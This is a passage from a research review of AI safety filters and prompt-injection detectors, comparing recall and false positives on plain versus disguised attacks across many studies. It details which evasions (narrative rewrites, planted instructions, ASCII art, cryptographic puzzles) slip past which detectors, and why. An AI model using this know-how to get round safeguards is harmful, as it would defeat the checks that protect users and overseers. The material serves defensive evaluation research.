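| BELLS-O: its own disguised requests and jailbreaks posted online | 19, mixed | 0.08 |

In these tests, guard models trained to recognise harmful content keep much the same ranking on the hard tier as on the easy one. However, both results come from older models that vary widely in quality, which makes the two rankings more likely to agree. On WildGuardTest, F1 scores on plain prompts range from 16 to 93, and the filter that scored 16 would rank near the bottom on any sensible hard tier. Even so, the top two filters on plain prompts swapped places on disguised ones.

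For general models, the easy tier can separate the poor performers from the rest, but it can't rank the best ones. Dedicated jailbreak and injection detectors need a different easy tier, since they weren't designed to catch plain harmful questions. The ranking on plain requests is least useful for likelihood filters and probes, which can rank near the top on one tier and near the bottom on the other.

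There is some evidence that requests, as opposed to disguises, share a scale of difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted a statistical model in which each harmful request has its own difficulty, the same for every safeguard. Differences between requests accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded on Vicuna and 50% on Llama 2. But these figures measure success against the whole system, including the language model. Four of the seven safeguards in the study left Vicuna's answers to the evasions almost unchanged, so the shared difficulty mostly reflects which requests Vicuna would answer.

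Researchers could settle the question for filters by testing every type of filter on the same requests, both plain and in each disguise, along with harmless requests in the same disguises. They would compare recall at the same false-positive rate and publish the verdict on every prompt. They could then give each filter a single ability score and each prompt a single difficulty score, and check how well those scores predict held-out verdicts. If adding a second ability, such as skill at decoding text, made the predictions much better, one scale would not be enough.

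BELLS-O already has most of the necessary prompts. It mainly lacks results for the guard models on its disguised requests and separate plain-tier scores for the 620 requests it disguised. More filters would also help. With ten, chance alone gives tau a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a value of 0.27 could mean a modest relationship or none. With 40, the standard deviation would be about 0.11, and the same value would be fairly good evidence that results on the easy tier help predict results on evasions.

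## Are hard tiers harder, or only less familiar?

If a filter catches 98% of explicit attacks but only 50% of evasions, there are two possible explanations. Evasions may be harder to recognise because the disguise hides what the filter needs to detect. Or they may differ from the filter's training data, a distribution shift that would lower recall even if evasions were inherently no harder to recognise. Adding examples of evasions to the training data will help more if the problem is unfamiliarity than if it is difficulty.

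An ordinary comparison between tiers can't separate the two causes, because explicit attacks are usually familiar as well as plain, and evasions are often unfamiliar as well as disguised. Here is an invented filter's recall in all four combinations:

| | Trained on attacks of this form | Not trained on attacks of this form |
|---|---|---|
| Plain attacks | 98% | 85% |
| Disguised attacks | 90% | 50% |

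A benchmark would typically compare the 98% with the 50%, a drop of 48 points. Training on the disguise would recover 40 of those points, leaving eight. The two rows would be identical if only familiarity mattered, and the two columns would be identical if only difficulty mattered.

Scores can also drop because benchmarks label inputs differently. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which is about classifiers in general, splits a fall in performance into three parts: a larger share of hard but familiar cases, a change in how inputs relate to the right answers, and poor results on cases that were rare or absent in training. The right answers can change between guardrail benchmarks because their definitions of an attack differ. A filter that learned to flag every jailbreak template will do badly on BELLS-O's harmless questions in such templates, even if the templates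 are familiar.

### Fifteen injection detectors on three benchmarks

The most detailed evidence about familiarity comes from research on prompt injection. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu used text from three benchmarks to test 15 detectors and two language models prompted as judges. AgentDojo simulates an agent that handles office work, travel, banking and team chat. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. BIPIA plants injections in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

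The two agent benchmarks list the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model to collect tool outputs known to be harmless. Liu then planted injections in the underlying data, repeated the calls, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version.

These are the results for seven of the detectors, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of the harmless inputs in the same test:

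| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 36.0% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |

PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and 13th on AgentDojo. Across all 15 detectors, Kendall's tau was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. None of these values differs significantly from zero. Leaving out PIGuard raises tau between BIPIA and AgentDojo only to 0.12, so PIGuard alone doesn't explain the low correlation.

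False positives were more consistent. The detectors' rankings by how many harmless tool outputs they flagged at their default thresholds had a tau of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. False positive rates on ordinary text did not predict those on tool outputs. For example, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages but 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of harmless τ-bench outputs.

These benchmarks differ in text format, injection placement and what the attacker asks for, so they can't be treated as an easy tier and a hard tier, and the low values of tau don't show that evasions are harder than explicit attacks. They do show that a detector can fail on explicit attacks in an unfamiliar setting. AgentDojo's injections are open commands addressed to the model, and PIGuard missed almost all of them at a 1% false-positive rate.

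Much of that failure came from the harmless text. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught nearly three-quarters of the AgentDojo injections but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. It gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a message confirming a password change. To flag only 1% of harmless outputs, Liu had to raise the threshold so far that nearly every injection fell below it. Recall at 1% FPR can therefore fall sharply because the harmless inputs are unfamiliar, even if the detector gives most attacks a high score.

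Liu also ran AgentDojo with two sets of attack templates. In the published results, the detector rankings on the two sets have a tau of 0.85, although the templates overlap a little. The ranking therefore largely held when the attack wording changed, but not when the benchmark changed.

### What the detectors had trained on

Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for text from the benchmarks and found 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA intended for training and 31% of the clean emails. The data contained none of the attacks in the test half, which the 95.1% figure is based on. Adding the training half back raised the figure only to 97.9%. PIGuard had trained on attacks from the same source as the test attacks, inserted into the same kinds of document, but had not memorised the test attacks themselves.

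Liu planted 62 attacks from another collection, InjecAgent, in τ-bench's product names. PIGuard's training data included 53 of them, but as short prompts and not inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine. Training on the wording of an attack apparently didn't help PIGuard detect it in a different setting, though with only nine new attacks, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

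Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks. The injections in its training set came from five sources, in which Liu found no BIPIA or InjecAgent attacks and no AgentDojo templates. But like the benchmark attacks, those injections were instructions planted in documents and tool responses. This supports Liu's conclusion that detectors work on inputs whose *form* resembles their training inputs. However, the searches could find only exact copies, and only these two detectors had enough published data to search.

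BIPIA also shows how an attack that is familiar to one detector can look hard when tested on others. Some of its injections are instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. The next-best detector caught 39%, and every other approach, including the judges, caught at most 20%. A benchmark builder who had tested everything except PIGuard would have put these injections in the hard tier.

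Familiarity doesn't explain all of the results. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two judges, can't have memorised AgentDojo because its training data ends six months before the benchmark's release. It still caught 55.3% of the injections in AgentDojo and 78.3% of those in τ-bench, well above the rates for many dedicated detectors.

Overlap with training data can also inflate scores on jailbreaks. Oblakov and colleagues found that their filter's training data overlapped with a jailbreak category in S-Eval, a public benchmark. The filter caught 99.6% of that category and 78.4% of the other 9,000 attacks. The category may also have been easy, so contamination may not explain the whole 21-point difference. Young suggests contamination as a possible reason for Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop on new prompts.

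*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) criticises several popular attack collections for relying on old, repetitive templates that many filters have trained on. Some of these templates are role-play jailbreaks, which other benchmarks would put in a hard tier. A filter could do well on such a tier because the disguises are old.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

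Training data is rarely published, so in *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin trained new classifiers to control what they had learned from. Fomin merged two of the 18 datasets because they used the same set-up, then used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which meant training 17 classifiers, each on all the datasets but one, and testing each on the dataset left out of its training. In ordinary cross-validation, every dataset contributes samples to both training and testing.

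The main classifier, a logistic regression on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. The drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models. It also varied by dataset, with accuracy falling from 99.5% to 79.4% on attempts to extract a password but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another dataset.

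Fomin then looked for dataset-specific shortcuts in the classifier. A tool called a sparse autoencoder split the model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. If *w* is a feature's weight in the classifier trained on everything, and *w*₍₋ᵢ₎ is its weight with dataset *i* left out, then:

retention = the lowest value of *w*₍₋ᵢ₎ / *w* over all datasets

A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. A retention near or below zero means the feature's usefulness depends on one dataset. With a cut-off of 0.5, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama, and 44% on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The share ranges from 14% to 56% for cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.7.

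Removing the 14 shortcuts that Fomin found on Llama changed AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts caused the fall in AUC. Seven standard remedies didn't close the gap either, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

The result most relevant to easy and hard tiers comes from leaving whole categories of attack out of the training data. Two of the datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of harmful requests. When Fomin left them out one at a time, the classifier caught 71.1% of the requests in the missing dataset, but it caught only 44.6% when both were left out. Accuracy on two jailbreak datasets hardly changed, from 70.8% to 69.8%. Trained without either AdvBench or HarmBench, the classifier did worse on their mostly explicit requests than on jailbreaks, as one would expect if familiarity matters.

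The small change for jailbreaks is less informative because the training data still included jailbreaks from other datasets, so this kind of attack never became completely unfamiliar.

The classifier also caught far more of AdvBench (90.8%) than of HarmBench (42.8%) when only the tested dataset was left out. But HarmBench isn't hard for every filter. Llama Guard, a guard model trained to recognise this sort of content, caught 97.4% of the 920 requests in the two sets combined. Even if all its misses were in HarmBench, it would have caught about 94% of that dataset.

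In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) found that some of the missing information was already in the language model. They added a short instruction after each prompt, asking the model to classify it, and trained the classifier on the activations at that point. On Llama, this raised the AUC on HarmBench, which was still absent from the training data, from about 81 to 91 on a 100-point scale. The average gain over nine datasets was at most about four points, and it was near zero on a third model, Qwen. Asking the model to sort prompts into "A" and "B", without mentioning attacks, worked about as well as naming the real categories.

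### Attacks that score near zero

The scores of missed attacks might also help distinguish difficulty from unfamiliarity. If evasions were only slightly harder to recognise than explicit attacks, many missed evasions should score just below the threshold, and lowering it a little would catch them.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas tested ProtectAI v2 and the two versions of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a collection of direct injections, then used the same threshold on other kinds of attack. The detectors' miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%, but the attacks they missed nearly always scored close to zero.

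This is partly an artefact of the very low thresholds. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had a threshold of 0.004, so every attack it missed scored below that. But the missed attacks had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, between two and 30 times lower than the thresholds, so they weren't clustered just under them.

Biswas also reset the thresholds using the harmless documents in which the attacks were planted, again allowing 1% false positives. The detectors then missed 68–100% of the planted attacks. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, misses on planted scams and misinformation rose from 22% to 68%, because the original threshold had flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents and had to be raised. Retuning could not fix these detectors because the harmless documents often scored as high as the attacks.

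AUC measures this overlap without depending on a threshold. The last column below is for planted instructions that change the form of the model's answer, for example by having it reply in another language:

| Detector | Direct injections | Jailbreaks | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.882 | 0.986 | 0.424 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.942 | 0.993 | 0.625 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 0.777 | 0.955 | 0.585 |
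| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted as a judge | 0.960 | 0.961 | 0.909 |

All three dedicated detectors were better at distinguishing jailbreaks from harmless prompts than at distinguishing direct injections from harmless prompts. Biswas explains that jailbreaks are close to the data these detectors were built to catch. Here again, familiar evasions were easier to detect than less familiar explicit attacks.

A score near zero means that the detector found almost nothing resembling an attack. The attack may have been unfamiliar, or its disguise may have been too hard for a small classifier to decode. The judge's results show that the planted instructions were recognisable. The judge missed 80.5% of them at its original threshold, but its AUC of 0.909 means that a better threshold would catch many more. However, it is a much larger model, so it may have succeeded because it was more capable, not because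 the attacks were more familiar to it.

Biswas tried to measure unfamiliarity by training a classifier to distinguish direct injections from each of the other kinds of attack. The classifier did this almost perfectly in every case, even for the jailbreaks that the detectors handled well, so a difference in wording does not by itself predict failure. But Biswas measured distance from the direct injections, not from the detectors' training data, and distance from the training data might still predict failure.

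### Simple classifiers on new datasets

If recognising evasions requires a deep understanding of language, guard models should do much better than simple classifiers on new data. Zizzo and colleagues tested this by training a word-based classifier (a random forest) and three small language models on one group of datasets, then testing them on new samples from that group and on a second group. They also tested existing guard models. The false-positive rates below follow from their published recall and precision:

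| Filter | Recall, first group | Recall, second group | FPR, first group | FPR, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 61.8% | 39.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| BERT | 91.7% | 74.7% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 91.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 75.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 49.7% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% | 94.4% | 1.9% | 5.2% |

DeBERTa caught almost as many of the new attacks as Granite Guardian, with fewer false positives. There were only 376 new attacks, so the difference in recall is about 13 prompts.

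The four classifiers the researchers trained all caught a smaller share of attacks in the second group, but unfamiliarity may not be the reason. The researchers did not train the guard models, so the first group was not necessarily closer to those models' training data. Yet recall fell by 24 points for Llama Guard 2, more than for any classifier the researchers trained, and rose by three points for Granite Guardian. The two groups clearly differ in ways that affect even filters the researchers did not train.

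Zizzo and colleagues suggest that either public datasets already represent the variety of jailbreaks well, so a classifier that needs little compute is good enough, or guard models generalise better but the available data is too narrow to show it. The second reading is plausible because the unseen datasets included collections of role-play jailbreaks, and the training data also contained jailbreaks that people had shared online.

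A new dataset can therefore still resemble a detector's training data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a classifier that caught nearly all jailbreaks of three types left out of its training, because the training data still included related types. It did worse on types with more distinctive strategies. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from families left out of its training, with no false positives. All four families were designed to extract an application's hidden instructions, so training on three of them gave the detector plenty of relevant examples for the fourth.

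### Evasions that stay hard

Some evasions remain harder even for filters trained on them, which is the best argument against the familiarity explanation. WildGuard was trained on prompts produced by the same process as WildGuardTest's, yet its F1 was still 6.2 points lower on the disguised prompts than on the undisguised ones. Llama Guard 2's F1 dropped by 39.5 points. If WildGuard's drop is a fair estimate of the disguises' inherent difficulty, that difficulty accounts for about a sixth of Llama Guard 2's drop, and unfamiliarity accounts for most of the rest. This estimate is rough because the models differ in other ways and some of the test labels are doubtful.

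Unfamiliar disguises also vary a great deal in difficulty. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested filters on harmful cybersecurity requests. They put the same requests into known jailbreaks and had a model rewrite them as narratives, using an automated check to confirm that the rewritten prompts still drew harmful answers. The probe, which reads Gemini's activations, had trained on neither disguise. These are the shares of attacks that each filter missed:

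| Filter | Plain requests | Known jailbreaks | Narrative rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

Neither the narratives nor the jailbreaks appeared in the probe's training data, so a difference in that data can't explain these results. The narratives were also the hardest form for the two prompted models, which had no special training for the task. Narratives may therefore be harder in themselves, perhaps because the harmful purpose is part of the story rather than a separate request. But the jailbreaks came from publicly available methods, so Gemini may have learned about them in its original training. That would make them familiar to all three filters, even though they weren't in the probe's training data.

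In the same research, one drop in detection came almost entirely from unfamiliarity. A standard probe trained on short prompts missed 87.9% of attacks in very long prompts, while the same type of probe trained on both short and long prompts missed 1.3%. A redesigned probe missed 3.0% without training on any long prompts, so developers can sometimes fix such failures without collecting new examples.

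Jailbreaks that people wrote and shared in 2023 also seem to have been more unfamiliar than hard. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of data and tested it on the next nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. When they retrained the detector every week on its own labels, misses fell from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It needed no new human labels because each week's jailbreaks were similar enough to earlier ones for it to label most of them correctly. Retraining this way fails for entirely new types of jailbreak. The detector missed some attacks with automatically optimised text, which a separate method caught by checking whether a suspected jailbreak made a model answer other harmful questions.

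At the other extreme, a small filter may be unable to catch some attacks however much it is trained. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, under a standard type of cryptographic assumption, an attacker can construct harmful prompts that a filter much faster than the model cannot reliably tell from harmless ones. The attacker hides the request in a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve and the filter does not. The proof shows that difficulty can depend on the gap in computing power between the filter and the model. It doesn't show that current products are vulnerable or that ordinary evasions are this hard, because it constructs a model suited to such puzzles.

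Most real evasions are probably partly harder and partly just less familiar. The general models tested on BELLS-O caught a median of only 10% of requests drawn as ASCII art, but no one trained those models on many such drawings to see how much they would improve.

### Crossing difficulty with familiarity

Researchers could separate the two causes by filling in all four cells of the table at the start of this section for a real filter. They would take several hundred harmful requests and a similar number of harmless ones, and write each in plain form and in several disguises. They would then train copies of the filter on equal numbers of examples, some only on plain prompts, some only on disguised ones and some on both. They would test the copies on requests that none had trained on, so that no copy could succeed by recognising a request.

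Parts of this design already exist. Tehabsim and colleagues noticed that one published set of attacks repeated a single request with different optimised endings, so they built a new set of 850 distinct requests, each with and without such an ending. Comparing the two versions of each request shows the effect of the disguise. To measure the effect of familiarity, they would also need to add disguised examples to the detector's stored attacks and rerun the test.

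The harmless prompts need the same disguises as the attacks in both training and testing. Otherwise, a filter that had only learned to flag the disguise could seem to have learned to recognize disguised attacks. Researchers would also have to set each threshold on plain and disguised harmless prompts together, because PIGuard's results on AgentDojo show how much unfamiliar harmless text can lower recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

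At least one disguise should be newly invented, because the language model underlying a filter may have learned about well-known jailbreaks before the experiment. Leaving related disguises out of training, first one at a time and then all together, would show how similar a training example has to be to help. Each version of the filter also needs several training runs. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, one detector caught 88.2% of an unfamiliar type of attack in one run and none in the other four.

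Even then, the results might not divide neatly into a share for difficulty and a share for familiarity. In the invented table, training on the right form of attack adds 40 points of recall for disguised attacks but only 13 for plain ones. The disguise lowers recall by eight points if the filter has trained on it and by 35 if the filter has trained on neither form. Unfamiliarity therefore accounts for either 40 or 13 of the 48 points, depending on which comparison comes first, so researchers should publish all four recalls rather than a single split. They should also repeat the experiment with filters of different sizes. If a larger filter catches a disguise that a smaller one still misses after training on thousands of examples, the disguise is hard for the smaller filter and not merely new to it.

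## Do training gains on one tier carry over to the other?

A developer whose filter misses too many evasions can add some to the training data and retrain the filter. The retrained filter may do better on both tiers or only on evasions like the added ones, and it may flag more harmless prompts. Researchers can't tell which of these happened from rankings, because rankings compare finished filters. They have to test a filter before and after training, or compare copies of it trained on different data.

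In experiments so far, gains carry over well to new examples of techniques in the training data, but much less to other techniques, unless the training covers many techniques.

### New examples of a familiar technique

*PIDS-Bench* has 35,000 prompts for training and testing injection detectors, plus five stress sets that its researchers froze so that later results would be comparable:

| Stress set | Prompts | Contents |
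|---|---|---|
| Disguised attacks | 405 | Injections with altered characters |
| Hard-benign prompts | 1,472 | Harmless prompts, mostly about security or AI |
| Domain shift | 2,000 | Injections and harmless text in medical, legal, financial and programming language |
| Structural shift | 1,998 | Injections and harmless prompts in unusual formats |
| Balanced subtypes | 2,297 | Six kinds of injection, for separate scores |

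The researchers trained three detectors, keeping all versions of a prompt, reworded or disguised, together in either the training data or the test data. The two neural detectors, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, each caught about 99% of the disguised attacks. Prompt Guard 2, which they tested without further training, caught 32%.

Training on the disguises explains little of that gap, because Prompt Guard 2 also caught only 37% of the injections in the main test set. Three other detectors tested as released caught a slightly larger share of the disguised attacks than of the injections in the main set. The two neural detectors did better mostly because they had trained on injections from the same sources. The default threshold of 0.5 may also have lowered Prompt Guard 2's detection rate, since Biswas used a far lower threshold for the same model.

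Every type of disguise in the stress set was also in the training data, and the researchers leave open how the detectors would handle a new one. Results on the domain-shift set suggest that even a new subject can cause a detector to miss injections. DistilBERT caught at least 99% of injections in medical, legal and financial language, but only 44% of those in programming language.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test. It follows a 1.7-billion-parameter guard model that the security company Sangfor put into production in March 2026. Over the next three months, the researchers retrained the model for six threats it had handled badly, producing versions v1 to v6. Three of the threats disguise a request with classical Chinese, role-play or mathematical notation. The other three use no jailbreak technique but contain material the model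 had not learned to flag, namely false claims about national territory, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling.

For each threat, language models wrote about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and the system kept 50–70% of all the examples. Each version started from the same base model and trained on all the data collected so far.

Ming and colleagues also tested the filter on published attacks that use the same three disguises but weren't used to train it. These sets contain only attacks, so recall can be calculated from the published F1 scores. Training on classical Chinese raised recall on the published classical-Chinese attacks from 60% to 89%. Training on role-play raised recall on the published role-play attacks from 80% to 96%, and training on mathematical notation raised it from 63% to 86% on the published attacks of that kind. The filter had therefore learned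 something about each technique that wasn't specific to Sangfor's examples.

### Other techniques

Ming and colleagues tested every version on all six threats, including those it hadn't trained on yet. This makes it possible to separate the benefit of training on other threats from the benefit of training on the threat itself. The scores are F1:

| Threat, in order of training | v0 | Just before its own update | Just after | v6 |
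|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Territorial claims | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Training on other threats raised scores on the last five threats by an average of 6.7 points before each had its own update, and lowered none of them. Their own updates then added an average of 36.3 points. By v6, later updates had lowered scores on the earlier threats by less than a point, presumably because each version was trained on the old data again.

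After the role-play update, the researchers added a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the filter for correct answers, to fix its remaining mistakes. This raised the score on every threat already in the training data, but lowered it from 73.2 to 68.7 on mathematical notation, which the filter hadn't trained on yet. In the first update, the same stage raised the score on dangerous safety advice by two points before the filter trained on it, so reinforcement learning doesn't consistently lower scores on threats the filter hasn't trained on yet.

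A larger model did better on some of the untrained threats. Ming and colleagues repeated the process with an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. Before any updates, it scored 16 points higher than the small model on classical Chinese and 12 points higher on mathematical notation. It was one point ahead on role-play and one to five points behind on the three new kinds of content. These results give some support to the view that general ability helps a filter detect disguised content. But a filter that can interpret a sentence about gambling may still fail to block it if it hasn't been trained to treat gambling as prohibited.

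Training on many techniques seems to help more with unfamiliar ones. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a guard model, DARWIN-Guard, by training Qwen3Guard-8B against an automated attacker whose collection of techniques grew from 50 to 200. Each of the 20 training rounds used 500 examples: 25 plain attacks, 25 disguised attacks, and 450 harmless prompts, half of them disguised. For each disguised example, the attacker tried up to 20 times to make the current version of the model classify it incorrectly.

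Qi and colleagues also made a fixed set of attacks from families of techniques that they had kept out of the training. The share of these attacks that got past the filter fell from 54% when the attacker used in training had 50 techniques to 26% when it had 200. That is a large improvement, but 26% is still far above the filter's average miss rate of 5% on public benchmarks. Some of the excluded families may have been in Qwen3Guard's original training data, which Qi and colleagues did not control.

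### What happens to explicit attacks

Training on evasions could make a filter worse at catching explicit attacks if it came to rely on signs of a disguise. Neither of these filters shows that problem. Here is the recall of DARWIN-Guard and of the model it started from:

| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard-8B | DARWIN-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| HarmBench | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| JBB-Behaviors | 98.0% | 100.0% |
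| OpenAI Moderation | 91.6% | 99.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 84.8% | 91.8% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 84.2% | 91.9% |
| JailbreakHub | 80.4% | 95.2% |
| Semantic Router | 74.8% | 87.6% |
| S-Eval | 52.0% | 90.0% |
| Average | 84.7% | 95.0% |

The first three are collections of plainly worded harmful requests, on which the old filter had almost no room to improve. JailbreakHub and Semantic Router are collections of jailbreaks, and recall on them rose by 15 and 13 points. The training also helped with plainly worded items in OpenAI Moderation, where the share of harmful items that the filter missed fell from 8.4% to 0.6%, a larger proportional reduction than on either collection of jailbreaks.

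S-Eval alone accounts for about 40% of the total gain, so the ten-point rise in the average overstates the improvement on a typical benchmark. The results show that a filter can learn from both explicit and disguised attacks without getting worse at either. But because half of the new training attacks were explicit, the results don't show whether training on disguised attacks improved recall on explicit ones.

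Sangfor's updates had little effect on general screening. From v0 to v6, F1 on six public benchmarks changed by −0.2 to +3.0 points, while scores on the six new threats rose by 14 to 78 points.

### What happens to harmless prompts

The filter can also learn to treat the disguise itself as the offence. Qi and colleagues tested for this by removing harmless prompts from DARWIN-Guard's training in two steps. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each version then flagged, first on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, and then on JBB-Benign, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones:

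| Training data | PIQA | JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.2% | 20.0% |
| No disguised harmless prompts | 18.5% | 41.0% |
| No harmless prompts at all | 41.8% | 75.0% |

Both reduced versions caught more attacks than the full one, so a benchmark that measured only recall would have ranked them higher. The PIQA result is more worrying because those questions aren't disguised. When the training data lacked disguised harmless examples, the filter flagged more ordinary questions too. With the full training data, DARWIN-Guard flagged fewer harmless prompts than the other guard models on both of the sets designed to provoke false alarms, so its higher recall did not come from flagging more prompts of every kind.

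Sangfor's improvement on role-play came almost entirely from fewer false positives. The original filter already caught 97.4% of role-play attacks, but it also flagged 66.9% of harmless role-play. After the update, it caught 97.7% of attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless role-play. On gambling, the original filter mainly missed harmful prompts, catching only 42.6% of them. The update raised that to 98.9% and lowered the false-positive rate from 17.8% to 1.5%.

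Lessons about harmless prompts may be just as narrow as lessons about attacks, however. The best evidence is an ablation in *PIDS-Bench*, an experiment that changes one ingredient of the training and leaves the rest alone. The researchers added 419 harmless prompts containing security-related language, then retrained the two neural detectors. They tested both on 600 hard-benign prompts that they had written themselves and 872 that they had selected from public collections, mostly real conversations with chatbots:

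| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, researchers' own prompts | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa, prompts from public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT, researchers' own prompts | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT, prompts from public collections | 46.1% | 39.0% |

Training on the new examples almost eliminated false positives on similar prompts. On public prompts from other sources, it didn't reduce DeBERTa's false positives, and DistilBERT's improvement was within the variation between training runs. Both models' false positive rates on the public prompts stayed far above the researchers' lenient target of 10%. Adding 100, 200 or 300 examples instead of 419 made no clear difference on these prompts, so the number of examples doesn't seem to have been the problem.

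A higher threshold wouldn't have fixed the false positives. In one of DeBERTa's runs before the new examples were added, 32% of all hard-benign prompts scored at least 0.9, well inside the range of real attacks. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts that were phrased like instructions, such as requests to play a character, and 25% of the rest.

The added examples left F1 on the main test set unchanged, but lowered it on the domain-shift set by 1.3 points for DeBERTa and 2.7 for DistilBERT. The published ablation doesn't include recall on the disguised attacks, so it's unclear whether teaching the detectors to tolerate security language also made them miss evasions. The obvious next step, which the researchers didn't try, is to add harmless prompts from public collections to the training data.

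### More attacks or more techniques

A developer can enlarge a training set without adding much variety, since thousands of differently worded attacks can use the same successful trick. The most direct study of this problem, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), concerns agents rather than filters. It collected successful injections and trained agents to ignore them while carrying on with the user's task.

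They used two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to attack small language models acting as agents on 560 practice tasks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer collected 4,282 successful attacks and PISmith collected 7,132. The researchers trained copies of the agent on each set, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of correct actions. They then tried three attacks that the agents had not trained on. These are the numbers of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three hijacked the agent:

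| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

In three of the four tests, the agent trained on PISmith's larger set of attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. Two of those differences are only one or two tasks, and the third, 11 tasks versus 19, falls just short of statistical significance if the two results are treated as independent. On Llama, the sets were also almost the same size (1,671 and 1,783 attacks). According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. The results are good evidence that a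 larger set doesn't guarantee a stronger defence, but they only weakly suggest that it makes the defence worse.

He et al. suspect that both tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, kept reusing a few techniques. To measure this, they had a language model describe how each successful attack worked and condensed the descriptions into a list of techniques. Another model scored from 0 to 1 how well the list explained attacks from a separate collection. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early.

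Their own tool, PIPETTE, gives the attacker an extra reward for a successful attack that the current list doesn't explain. It reached about 0.60, and the agents trained on its attacks were the hardest to hijack in all four tests. However, its attack sets were also the largest, with 8,299 attacks for Qwen and 2,112 for Llama, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Help Net Security also notes that the researchers haven't checked the scoring model against human judgment.

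The experiments with DARWIN-Guard come closer to isolating the effect of variety because Qi and colleagues gave several versions of the filter the same number of training examples. Average recall over the nine benchmarks was 90.3% when the attacker had a fixed collection of 100 techniques, and 92.5% when it had 200. Recall was 95.0% with the growing collection, even though the attacker had fewer than 200 techniques for most of the training.

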